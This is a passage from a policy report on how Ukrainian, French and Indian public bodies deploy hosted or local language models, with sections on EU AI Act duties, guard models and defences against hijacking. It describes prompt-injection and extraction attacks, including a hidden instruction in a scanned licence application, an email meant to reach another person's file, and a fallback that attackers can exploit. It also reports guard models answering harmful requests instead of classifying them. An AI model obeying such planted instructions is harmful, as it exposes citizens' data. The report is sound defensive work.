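Ukrainians use government services through an app and website called Diia. Its assistant, Diia.AI, runs on Google's closed Gemini model, on servers in the European Union. Kyslyi calls this an interim solution. Google provides the tokens for free, which may make Gemini harder to replace.

The assistant runs partly on Diia's own servers and partly in Google's cloud. When someone asks for a certificate, software on the Ukrainian side replaces the personal data with codes before the request goes to Gemini, then puts the real data back into the answer. According to the government website Digital State, the cloud model has no access to state registry data, and every request passes through a filter for harmful or suspicious content.

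This suits Diia because Gemini needs little information about the user. When someone requests an income certificate, Gemini has to identify which document they want, and Diia's own systems can fill in the name and figures. A model that summarises a patient's file, however, needs its contents, and removing everything that could identify the patient would often make the summary useless.

Users tried to break the assistant as soon as it became available. In dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, Bornyakov, by then acting minister, says that during the trial on Diia's website the assistant issued more than 350,000 certificates but received over 6 million requests. A very large share of the requests were attempts to extract information or get around its rules, so the developers had to add another layer of protection.

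The total number of attempted attacks is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites a ministry update saying that the website's assistant had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. Even if only one in a hundred of those messages was an attack, there were 20,000 attempts. Bornyakov did not say whether any succeeded.

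A local model would have attracted the same attacks. The ministry needed extra protection even with a frontier model and whatever safeguards Google provides, so a public body that offers millions of people an open-weight model with no added safeguards should expect to add considerably more protection. These attackers typed their requests directly, so Diia's experience shows little about attacks that hide instructions in documents.

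Diia also limited what the assistant could do. When it moved into the app in May 2026, it handled only residence records for adults, residence records for children, and payment of traffic fines. Three million people used it in the first month.

### Licence applications on a local Gemma model

Another Ukrainian ministry, responsible for the economy, environment and agriculture, runs an open-weight model on hardware in a Ukrainian data centre. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* describes how the system reviews applications for veterinary licences:

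1. Qwen 2.5 7B VL, a small Chinese model that can read images, extracts the text from scanned documents.
2. The software adds information from government registries.
3. Google's Gemma 3 27B checks whether the application is complete and consistent, and whether the applicant meets requirements such as minimum age and education.
4. Gemma recommends issuing the licence, rejecting the application or reviewing it by hand.
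5. An official decides.

The use of Qwen fits Kyslyi's position better than Bornyakov's, since the model runs on a closed network in Ukraine.

Google DeepMind says the system is hosted locally because Ukraine legally requires AI in public services to run on closed infrastructure without cloud connections. This is hard to reconcile with Diia.AI. Perhaps the rule applies only when the model receives protected data, which the coding in Diia is supposed to prevent.

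The ministry compared several open models and chose Gemma for its accuracy, logical consistency and auditability. The software logs every input, output and rule, so staff can reconstruct why the model recommended a rejection. Google DeepMind mentions no test of hijacking, though the ministry may have done one. Such a test would be worthwhile because every document comes from someone who wants a licence. An applicant could add faint text to a scan, claiming that an official had already checked the diploma, and Gemma might treat that as true. The registry data and the official's decision both limit the damage, provided the official still opens the documents when Gemma recommends approval.

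Google DeepMind says the system has greatly reduced processing time and lowered the rejection rate, but it gives no figures and has an obvious interest in reporting success. A lower rejection rate could mean that applicants are correcting their mistakes sooner, as the ministry hoped, or that the system is overlooking faults.

The ministry planned to extend the system to other licences and fine-tune Gemma on Ukrainian documents. At the same time, it planned to build a framework for evaluating performance and accuracy. Such a framework could easily miss a change in how the model reacts to manipulated documents.

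### The delayed national model

The mobile operator Kyivstar is developing and funding Ukraine's national model, Siaivo, and will hand it over to the state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. Siaivo is a version of Gemma trained further on Ukrainian texts. In Poland, public research institutions similarly built PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models, largely on Llama and Mistral models.

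Bornyakov gave several reasons for building it. Ukraine didn't want to pay foreign companies millions of dollars, and the armed forces intended to use AI in systems that coordinate troops and monitor the enemy. Existing models also struggled with the way some Ukrainians speak, such as the mix of Ukrainian, Russian and Bulgarian used in Bornyakov's home town.

The ministry compared Gemma with other open-weight models, including Mistral's and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Kyslyi says Gemma and Mistral matched closed services on many performance tests, but did not mention refusals or hijacking. Results on either could have changed the ranking, since general ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists hidden instructions.

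Siaivo has missed several release dates. Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ* reports that the first version was due by December 2025 and then in late spring 2026. In June the team was still finishing a trial model with 4 billion parameters, used to practise training and testing before the larger one. The next target was mid-November.

In August Oksana Ferchuk, the new head of the ministry, gave a new schedule, with a test version expected by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reports that in November the developers were still looking for volunteers to correct scanned texts for the training data. The autumn release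 that Reuters had reported in July therefore did not happen.

Економічна правда reports that Siaivo is based on Gemma 4, while InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports Gemma 3. The team may have switched, which would be sensible after such a delay. InternetUA also expects Siaivo to power Diia.AI, but Ferchuk said she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. If she is right, the interim solution on Gemini could last for years.

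Siaivo has more detailed testing plans than most public systems. More than 70 experts will assess its language, knowledge of culture and history, ethics, legality and technical quality. The safety tests cover invented facts, disinformation, bias and discriminatory answers. These are reasonable priorities for a model meant to know Ukrainian history, but Siaivo will also work in military and government systems, where resistance to hijacking matters more. Bornyakov expects attacks immediately after the release, and defences against hidden instructions were still being developed in December 2025.

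Ukraine still depends on Google while it builds its Gemma-based model, because Google supplies secure processors outside the country for training. The finished model then moves to Ukrainian data centres, so the state doesn't depend on Google while using it. This is a clear improvement on Diia.AI if continuity is the main concern.

### French job centres and Paris hospitals

France Travail, the French public employment service, chose models from the French company Mistral. Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that it would use them in ChatFT, a writing assistant for advisers, and in MatchFT, which matches job seekers with vacancies. ChatFT had begun to reach advisers by late 2024. Sopra Steria, a contractor, puts the number of advisers at 55,000 in its video *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*. Advisers also use Mistral's models to summarise job seekers' histories and look up labour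 law, according to Mistral AI's *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI* (2026).

It is less clear where the models run. France Travail publishes its own tool for running models with vLLM, a program many organisations use to host open-weight models. This suggests that it hosts at least some of its models itself. Bayes Impact, a non-profit supplier, names France Travail and the Paris hospitals as users of its agent platform in *Sovereign AI for public services*. But the platform can run on a customer's own servers or on Google Cloud, and Bayes Impact doesn't specify which these two use.

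Bayes Impact also reports that a mid-range open model exposed faults in its tools that larger cloud models had worked around. An institution that develops an application with a frontier model and later moves it to a local one could run into the same problem.

France Travail had more money for AI than most public bodies. It spent €18.7 million from 2023 to 2025, according to *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by three French government inspectorates. In the same period, the state's central digital department committed €8.7 million and all the ministries together committed €26.2 million.

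Evidence of how well the tools work is scarce. Researchers at Japan's national labour institute, JILPT (2025), looked for an evaluation of France Travail's AI projects but found none. They report that humans make the final decisions, partly because of concerns about discrimination. They also describe LegO, a tool that checks job advertisements for unlawful content with 82% accuracy. At that rate, it would misjudge about 1,800 of 10,000 advertisements, and advisers sometimes spend more time supporting the software than helping job seekers. JILPT does not list LegO among the tools that use generative AI, so the figure is weak evidence about Mistral's models, but human review of ChatFT or MatchFT could become just as time-consuming.

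In its tender *ACQUISITION D'UNE SOLUTION D'AGENT CONVERSATIONNEL* (2025), France Travail sought software that guides people outside the institution through scripted conversations. A script gives a hostile user fewer ways to manipulate the software than a free conversation does.

By September 2025, AP-HP, the public hospital group in Paris, had not provided staff with a general AI assistant. Its *Annexe à la charte informatique relative à l'utilisation de services d'intelligence artificielle* (2025) mentions an internal chat service with a Mistral model only as an example of what AP-HP did not have. For harmless tasks, staff could use outside services such as ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat, preferably European ones. The charter forbids staff to enter any patient data into any outside service.

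The ban covers data with names removed, because the context may still identify the person. A 34-year-old with a rare disease in a small town is easy to recognise without a name. AP-HP's staff therefore couldn't use the method Ukraine uses for Diia, or the one the London hospitals used when they sent records without names or dates to GPT-4.

In August 2025, AP-HP also checked some frontier models for invented facts. It asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, without web access, which Paris metro station had been renamed in 2022 to thank health workers. No station had been renamed for that reason, but most of the models named one, and no two named the same one.

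Staff may still use AI tools under a strict ban. Drawing on a survey of local authorities, Letier and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of French public employees may use AI tools without authorisation. If some doctors would otherwise paste patient notes into a public chatbot, an approved local model could reduce risk even if it is clearly weaker than that chatbot. But it would have to be good enough for doctors to want to use it.

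### Armed forces

The United States is the clearest example of a defence buyer that chose frontier models. In July 2025 its Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department and Anthropic later split over how the military could use the models, not over how well they worked. A smaller country has less influence over American suppliers, so it has more reason to want model weights it can keep.

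India may go much further. Senior officials told Business Standard in November that the government was likely to promote Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). One said this could include asking critical departments to stop using foreign frontier models and agents altogether. The armed forces were already developing language models for isolated networks, and the government had asked them to consider models from its IndiaAI programme.

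This was still a proposal in early December, and the officials were anonymous. The responsible minister had promised a separate government consultation paper on AI within a month of 8 October, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that it had not appeared.

India's stated motive is independence. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began to plan domestic AI infrastructure after the Fable 5 suspension, to limit the effect of future restrictions. The armed forces would need the model weights as well as an Indian supplier to be fully protected from such restrictions.

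One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. This figure is almost meaningless without a named test, because the gap with frontier models can vary as much between tasks as it did for GLM-5.2. An air force that wants help with maintenance manuals would need to look at very different test results from one that wants an agent to write flight software.

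A complete ban would also stop Indian defence bodies from using foreign frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own software, unless it made an exception for code that isn't secret.

### What the buyers asked for

The published criteria overlap a good deal. The table shows only what each body has made public, so a body may have confidential tests in areas left blank.

| System | Model and location | Published reasons | Published safety measures |
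|---|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Gemini, Google servers in the EU | Temporary solution, free tokens | Coded personal data, request filter, extra protection after attacks |
| Veterinary licences, Ukraine | Gemma 3 27B, Ukrainian data centre | Accuracy, consistency, auditability, local hosting | Full logs, decision by an official |
| Siaivo, Ukraine | Gemma, Ukrainian data centres after training abroad | Control, cost, language | Planned tests for invented facts, disinformation and bias |
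| ChatFT and MatchFT, France | Mistral models, location unclear | Help for advisers, faster job searches | Final decisions by humans |
| Defence and aerospace, India (proposal) | Indian models | Independence from foreign technology | None |

Accuracy and language skills are easy to compare because ready-made tests exist. In August 2026 Ukraine's digital ministry launched a public ranking of models, partly to help the state choose models for its own applications. The ranking covers translation, reading comprehension, knowledge, reasoning and following complex instructions, according to InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). A version of Gemma 4 was among the leaders. The developers plan to add the ethics of answers and cost of use later. A ministry that relied on the current ranking could choose a model that follows instructions very well, including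 those from an attacker.

Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique (2026) also measured the usefulness of the French government's AI assistant. One group of staff wrote an email without the assistant and summarised a text with it, while another group did the reverse. This is a good way to test whether an assistant helps, but testing its resistance to attacks requires a different experiment.

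Letier and colleagues want public contracts to require documentation, auditability, traceability and reversibility (the buyer's ability to leave the supplier). They propose standard clauses that any administration could use. Documentation and auditability would make safety testing easier, but a supplier could satisfy both without ever testing whether the system can be hijacked.

For hospitals, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026), a guide from the French health authority HAS, comes closer to covering a system's whole life cycle. It has chapters on contracts, checking that a system suits the local setting, and updates and monitoring, as well as one on generative AI. A hospital that followed these steps in order would at least test a model on its own patients' records before use and again after an update.

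French ministries also tend to build similar assistants separately, which Letier and colleagues criticise as wasteful. The duplication is a safety problem too, because if five ministries each run their own version of a model, each has to do its own red-teaming, and a flaw that one finds may stay in the other four.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, filter job applications or prioritise emergency patients, and many AI-based medical devices. An assistant that only improves the wording of letters would normally not be high-risk. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively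 for military, defence or national security purposes.

Deployers of high-risk systems must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign trained people to oversee the system
- monitor it and report serious incidents
- keep its logs for at least six months

Public bodies must usually also assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties are the same for hosted and local models.

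Providers have to do much more, including managing risks throughout the system's life, writing technical documentation and showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is protection against attacks that exploit the system's weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model fail. This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring tests for hijacking.

A public body can become a provider without selling anything. If France Travail bought a finished matching system, the vendor would be the provider. But if it built MatchFT itself on a Mistral model, and MatchFT counted as high-risk, France Travail would probably be the provider. Using a hosted frontier model instead would not change this, because the extra duties come from building the system, not from the open weights. But institutions that download a model nearly always build something with it.

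A deployer also becomes a system's provider if it substantially changes a high-risk system or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that used its letter-writing assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first would become the provider, even if it had not changed the model's weights.

Separate rules apply to the developers of general-purpose models such as Gemma and Qwen. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Hospitals will not get near this. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. If computation per token is about the same, the threshold is

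$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 5 \times 10^{12}$$

tokens. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on 1,000 letters of 2,000 tokens, with three passes through the data, uses six million, or about a millionth of that.

However, the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety, since training on a hundred harmless examples can undo much of a model's refusal training. The guidelines would not cover a change of that size. The hospital would retest the model only if the rules for high-risk systems required it or if it chose to do so.

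The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A public body that signs a multi-year contract now would still be using the system on those dates, so it has good reason to ask for the documentation and test results at the start.

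Compliance takes skills that many institutions lack. Despite its spending on AI, France Travail (2026) issued a tender for outside help with data protection law, the AI Act and the security approval of its information systems. A district hospital with two IT specialists would find it much harder to act as the provider of a high-risk system, and might do better to buy a finished product that runs on the hospital's own servers.

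## Safeguards a local deployment needs, and mixed arrangements

An institution that downloads a model has to build most of the safeguards itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, some organisations will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own service. Filters for harmful text are less reliable than their published scores suggest. Limits on what the model can open, send or change usually protect better, and they work with any model.

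### What a provider does for its customers

| Task | What a frontier provider does | What a local operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Runs small models that check requests and answers | Its own filter, with rules that suit its work |
| Misuse monitoring | Searches many conversations for patterns of abuse | Someone who looks for stolen accounts and repeated failed attacks |
| Logging | Stores prompts and answers for a set period | Well-protected records of prompts, answers and tool use |
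| Incident response | Takes reports of new attacks and closes accounts | A named person who can disconnect the assistant, at night too |
| Updates | Changes the model and filters for everyone | Staff who follow security news and test new versions |

Providers put a lot of work into safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A hospital can't match that, but it doesn't have to, because much of the providers' work goes into stopping strangers from using the model to attack other people's computers.

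Forrester describes these safeguards as a control that the customer depends on but doesn't operate. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On 7 August 2026, about five weeks after Fable returned to service, Anthropic loosened the biology filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. This should help with everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. A hospital that ran its own filter could have changed the rule the same day its doctors complained.

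### How a guard model works

A guard model is a separate model, usually a small one, that judges whether a text is safe. It normally works in four steps:

1. The software sends the user's request to the guard model.
2. If the guard model classes the request as unsafe, the software blocks it or passes it to a person.
3. Otherwise the main model writes an answer.
4. The guard model checks the answer before the user sees it.

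Most guard models learn from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight alternative that reads a written policy along with each text. A court could write a policy that allows descriptions of violence in judgments, and a benefits office could write one that forbids giving out another claimant's address. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reading the policy each time is slow. In its own service, a small, fast filter picks out suspicious material, and the slower model reviews only that. This kind of review has still taken up to 16% of all computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

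Simple guard models add little delay. *RealGuard* (2026) lists 29 milliseconds per check for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 62 for Llama Guard 4. A guard model that wrote out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds, while the paper's own design, which reasons without writing out the steps, took 57. Checking both the request and the answer would add only about 1.6 seconds even with the slowest of these models.

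Memory may be a bigger problem. A guard model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. On an 80-gigabyte card, it would fit beside a 90-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits, but gpt-oss-120b leaves little room for anything else.

### What guard models miss

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models that anyone can download on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from published collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, nearly all of them harmful. Some results, in per cent:

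| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Correct on published prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

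The guard model that did best on published prompts got only a third of the new ones right. Young suspects that some developers trained their guard models on the published collections. The new prompts were also harder, because many presented a harmful aim as ordinary business. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, and a guard model that sees only the question can't tell the difference. The drop shows that the guard models are weak against the kind of polite, plausible request that a ministry is likely to receive, though it doesn't prove that they had memorised the old prompts.

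Newer guard models may be better. The one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) missed only 3.3% of the attacks in a public collection not used to train it, but it may do worse on prompts written for a particular office. Young also tested only in English, so a hospital that works in Dutch or Estonian would have to run its own tests.

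Two of the guard models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. An operator can prevent most of the harm by having the software discard any output that isn't an expected verdict.

### False alarms

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, Meta's PromptGuard 0.6% and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%. These rates are much lower than the 8.8% for Qwen3Guard in Young's tests, partly because the two studies used different harmless prompts. A filter that rarely flags harmless prompts may also miss harmful ones. In Young's tests, Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged harmless prompts but let through nearly four-fifths of the harmful ones.

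Even a modest rate produces a lot of false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Saint-Luc's staff send about 49,000 messages a year. If one in 1,000 were harmful, Qwen3Guard would correctly flag

$$49 \times 0.82 \approx 40$$

and wrongly flag

$$48{,}951 \times 0.088 \approx 4{,}308$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would then be genuine, and reviewers would probably soon stop checking them closely. A guard model makes more sense on a public chatbot, where a larger share of messages is hostile, than on an assistant for ward doctors.

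### Cheaper defences

The simplest defence is to remind the model to act responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models that had carried out more than 80% of harmful instructions in their robot study, adding one reminder to the standing instructions and another after each request. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fifteen models improved, by at most 13 points, and none got below 71.9%. The reminder is easy to add, but a robot that obeys 85 harmful instructions in 100 is hardly safer than one that obeys 90. A reminder can help more with a narrower problem, such as the hidden instructions in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

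Jaiswal and colleagues compared five defences on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 long and elaborate jailbreaks. The percentages are the share of jailbreaks that still worked:

| Defence | Extra computation | Results for some of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking known phrases in the request | Very little | About 42% for Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% for Gemma 3 1B |
| Comparing the request's meaning with stored attacks | Moderate | About 25–30% for the larger models |
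| Stricter standing instructions | Very little | About 39% for Llama 3.2 3B, near zero for two smaller models |
| Writing several answers and taking a vote | Three to five times as much | About 13–15% for two smaller models |
| Having a second model check the answer | Up to twice as much | About 9.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, zero for two others |

Checking the answer worked best for every model, and blocking known phrases worked worst overall. A likely reason is that an attacker can reword a request in many ways, but a harmful answer still has to contain the harmful material.

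How much the defences helped is less certain, because the researchers tested the models without defences on easier prompts. Llama 3.2 1B gave in to 7 of those 73 prompts (9.6%), almost the same rate as with the answer check. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, one of the two models with a perfect score, gave in to only one of the 73 without a defence. The ranking of the defences is therefore better evidence than the percentages. All 74 prompts in the defence tests were attacks, so the tests don't show how many ordinary requests each defence would block.

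### Controls outside the model

It is better to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit what they can achieve. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares a language model to a deputy whom outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. In older software, attackers could similarly insert commands into a database through a web form, and developers fixed this by strictly separating commands from data. That fix isn't possible with language models, so David C thinks the problem may never go away completely and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

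David C recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more access than that person has. This would stop the man who emailed a benefits office a hidden instruction, hoping to find his former wife, because the assistant could open his file but not hers while handling his message. The office would have to verify who sent the message, since anyone can forge a sender's address. The rule would also slow some honest work, because a claim for a whole household may involve several people's files, and a clerk would have to open the others.

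Read-only access is a simpler safeguard, because an assistant that can't write to the records can't delete an allergy or change a bank account number, whether through an attack or a mistake. Narrow tools also limit what an attacker can read. A successful attack could copy the whole benefits database if the assistant can run any query on it, but would get only a date if the assistant's only tool looks up one claimant's next payment date.

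Human approval suits actions that staff can't undo. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* recommends it for sending emails outside the organisation, changing access permissions, running scripts and sharing data. ASD (2026) linked an incident to the risk of agents behaving in unintended ways, and in August it recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

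Requiring a clerk to approve every reply doesn't work, however. A benefits office that receives 20,000 documents a month has about 950 replies to approve each working day. At 30 seconds each, that takes about eight hours, and a clerk who does it all day is likely to miss a reply with the wrong file attached. The office could let the assistant send standard replies that have no attachments and have a clerk approve the rest.

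ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with foreign partners, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that processes benefit claims, whether the model is local or hosted. Many institutions will probably not accept that, but they could at least start with tasks such as booking rooms and give the agent more access only after it has worked well for some months.

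Logs help catch attacks in progress. Attackers usually need several attempts, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls. An assistant that suddenly tries to open 30 files it isn't allowed to read is a much clearer sign of an attack than a strangely worded email.

### Staff and skills

Lu and colleagues list what a government needs to run its own model in daily service, including protection against hijacking and data theft, access controls, and logs that auditors can use. They suggest that governments can pay hosting platforms to do some of this work. They don't estimate how many people the work requires, but the benefits office can roughly calculate this from the volume of work.

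The office's 20,000 documents a month come to 240,000 a year. At PromptGuard's false alarm rate, staff would review 1,440 false alarms a year, which would take 72 hours at three minutes each. At Qwen3Guard's rate, they would review 21,120, which would take 1,056 hours, or nearly two-thirds of a full-time post. Choosing and adjusting the guard model well could therefore save the office more than half a salary.

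Covering nights and weekends costs much more. A week has 168 hours, and one employee covers about 30 of them after holidays, sickness and training, so one person on duty at all times takes

$$\frac{168}{30} = 5.6$$

or about six employees. Running the server, testing new versions and maintaining the filters might take another one or two. An office with an existing security team that already works nights could therefore manage with about two extra people, while one that started from nothing would need about eight. An office that can safely switch its assistant off at 6 pm doesn't need the night shift at all.

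Recruiting even two specialists may be difficult. Dario Maisto, a Forrester analyst, says in ITPro's *The hidden cost of sovereign AI* that the technical workforce is the only measure of digital sovereignty that the firm expects to worsen over the next five years. Small teams are also fragile, because if one of two specialists leaves, the other can't cover every holiday. Sharing a team among several hospitals would help with both problems.

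A customer of a frontier service avoids some of this work, mainly on the server and the filters, but still has to set access limits, decide which actions need approval and monitor its own logs.

### Mixed arrangements

An institution can use both kinds of model, and the most common idea is to send sensitive work to a local model and the rest to a frontier service. Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 requests a year, 30,000 of them sensitive, and its sorting software misses 2% of the sensitive ones. The hospital would send 600 sensitive requests to the frontier service, perhaps without anyone noticing. Sorting by origin is safer than sorting by content, because if everything from the patient-record system goes to the local model, no software has to guess whether a letter is sensitive.

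Sorting by sensitivity also tends to send difficult cases to the weaker model, because sensitive cases are often difficult. For example, the weaker model would handle a suspected child abuse case, while the frontier model would handle routine work such as editing the canteen menu.

A second option is to strip out personal data before calling an outside model, as Ukraine does for Diia. The stripping software has to find almost everything. If a letter contains 20 identifying details and the software finds each one 99% of the time, the chance that it finds them all is

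$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one letter in five would still contain at least one. Even perfectly stripped letters can identify someone with an unusual history. The software can also remove too much. If it treats "Parkinson" as a surname, the outside model may summarise a neurological case without the diagnosis.

An institution can also keep its documents in its own database and give a purchased model only the passages needed for each question. Lu and colleagues describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a government training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. The model also runs in a controlled environment, so the passages don't reach the provider. They suggest this kind of arrangement after describing a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable.

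A closed model in a "sovereign cloud" offers nearly frontier quality on servers inside the country. But Maisto points out that local hosting doesn't prevent foreign control if the company that owns the servers and software answers to another country's laws. A ministry should therefore find out who can switch the service off, as well as where the servers are. The arrangement between France, Germany, Mistral and SAP tries to prevent foreign control through European data centres and a supervisory board of Europeans.

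The last option is to use a frontier service every day and keep a local model for outages. The local model may not work when staff need it, because developers will have written the instructions and tools for the frontier model, and the local server may be too small for a full day's traffic. Anthropic's fallback for Fable returned nothing in the biomedical tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, so even a frontier provider's fallback can fail. The institution could find such faults by switching all its work to the local model for one ordinary day each month. The software should switch only when the service is down. If it also switches when the frontier model refuses a request, an attacker can reach the weaker model by asking for something harmful.

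### Four options for a benefits office

The risk formula from the beginning multiplies the number of exposures, the chance of failure, the share of failures that nobody catches in time, and the harm. The benefits office can use it to compare four arrangements:

- a bare local model that can send and delete files
- the same model with a guard model, access limits and human approval
- a frontier service with the provider's filters but no limits of the office's own
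- a mixed arrangement, in which half the documents go to the guarded local model and half go to the frontier service without personal data, and each model can replace the other in an outage

All the numbers are illustrative. A wrong letter that reaches a claimant counts as one unit of harm. The local model makes serious errors in 3% of letters and the frontier model in 2%, and clerks catch 90% of these errors. One document in 10,000 contains an attack, or 24 a year. Attacks fool the local model 20% of the time and the frontier model 2% of the time. The office's own controls stop 90% of the attacks that fool the model, and each one that gets through does 100 units of harm.

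There is a 1% chance each year that the provider exposes the office's letters, and an exposure would do 10,000 units of harm. In the mixed arrangement, half the letters are at risk, and stripping protects four-fifths of those. The local server is down on 6 of the 250 working days (2.4%) and the frontier service on 3 (1.2%). A day without the assistant does 20 units of harm, and the mixed arrangement's fallback works 80% of the time.

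| Failure | Bare local | Guarded local | Frontier | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 240,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 1 = 720 | 720 | 240,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 480 | 240,000 × 0.025 × 0.1 × 1 = 600 |
| Hijacking | 24 × 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 480 | 24 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 48 | 24 × 0.02 × 1 × 100 = 48 | 24 × 0.11 × 0.1 × 100 ≈ 26 |
| Exposure by the provider | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 = 100 | 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 10 |
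| Outages | 250 × 0.024 × 1 × 20 = 120 | 120 | 250 × 0.012 × 1 × 20 = 60 | 250 × 0.018 × 0.2 × 20 = 18 |
| Total | 1,320 | 888 | 688 | 654 |

The table leaves out break-ins at the office itself, which threaten the case files under every arrangement, and the time staff spend on false alarms and on running two systems.

The safeguards remove a third of the bare local model's risk, all of it from hijacking. They do nothing about wrong letters, which make up most of what is left. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how many errors the local model makes:

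| Local model's error rate | Bare local | Guarded local | Frontier | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,080 | 648 | 688 | 534 |
| 3% | 1,320 | 888 | 688 | 654 |
| 4% | 1,560 | 1,128 | 688 | 774 |

If the local model's error rate is 4%, the frontier service is clearly the best choice. If the local model is as accurate as the frontier model, the guarded local model is better. The two options are equally good when the local error rate is about 2.2%. The office could find out which case applies by having experienced clerks check a few thousand letters from each model, which would be tedious but much cheaper than choosing wrongly.

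The comparison is also a little unfair to the frontier service, because the office could put the same access limits and approval steps around it. Those controls would cut its hijacking risk from 48 to about 5 and its total to 645. At the original 3% error rate, that total is slightly better than the mixed arrangement's, and the office would have only one system to run.
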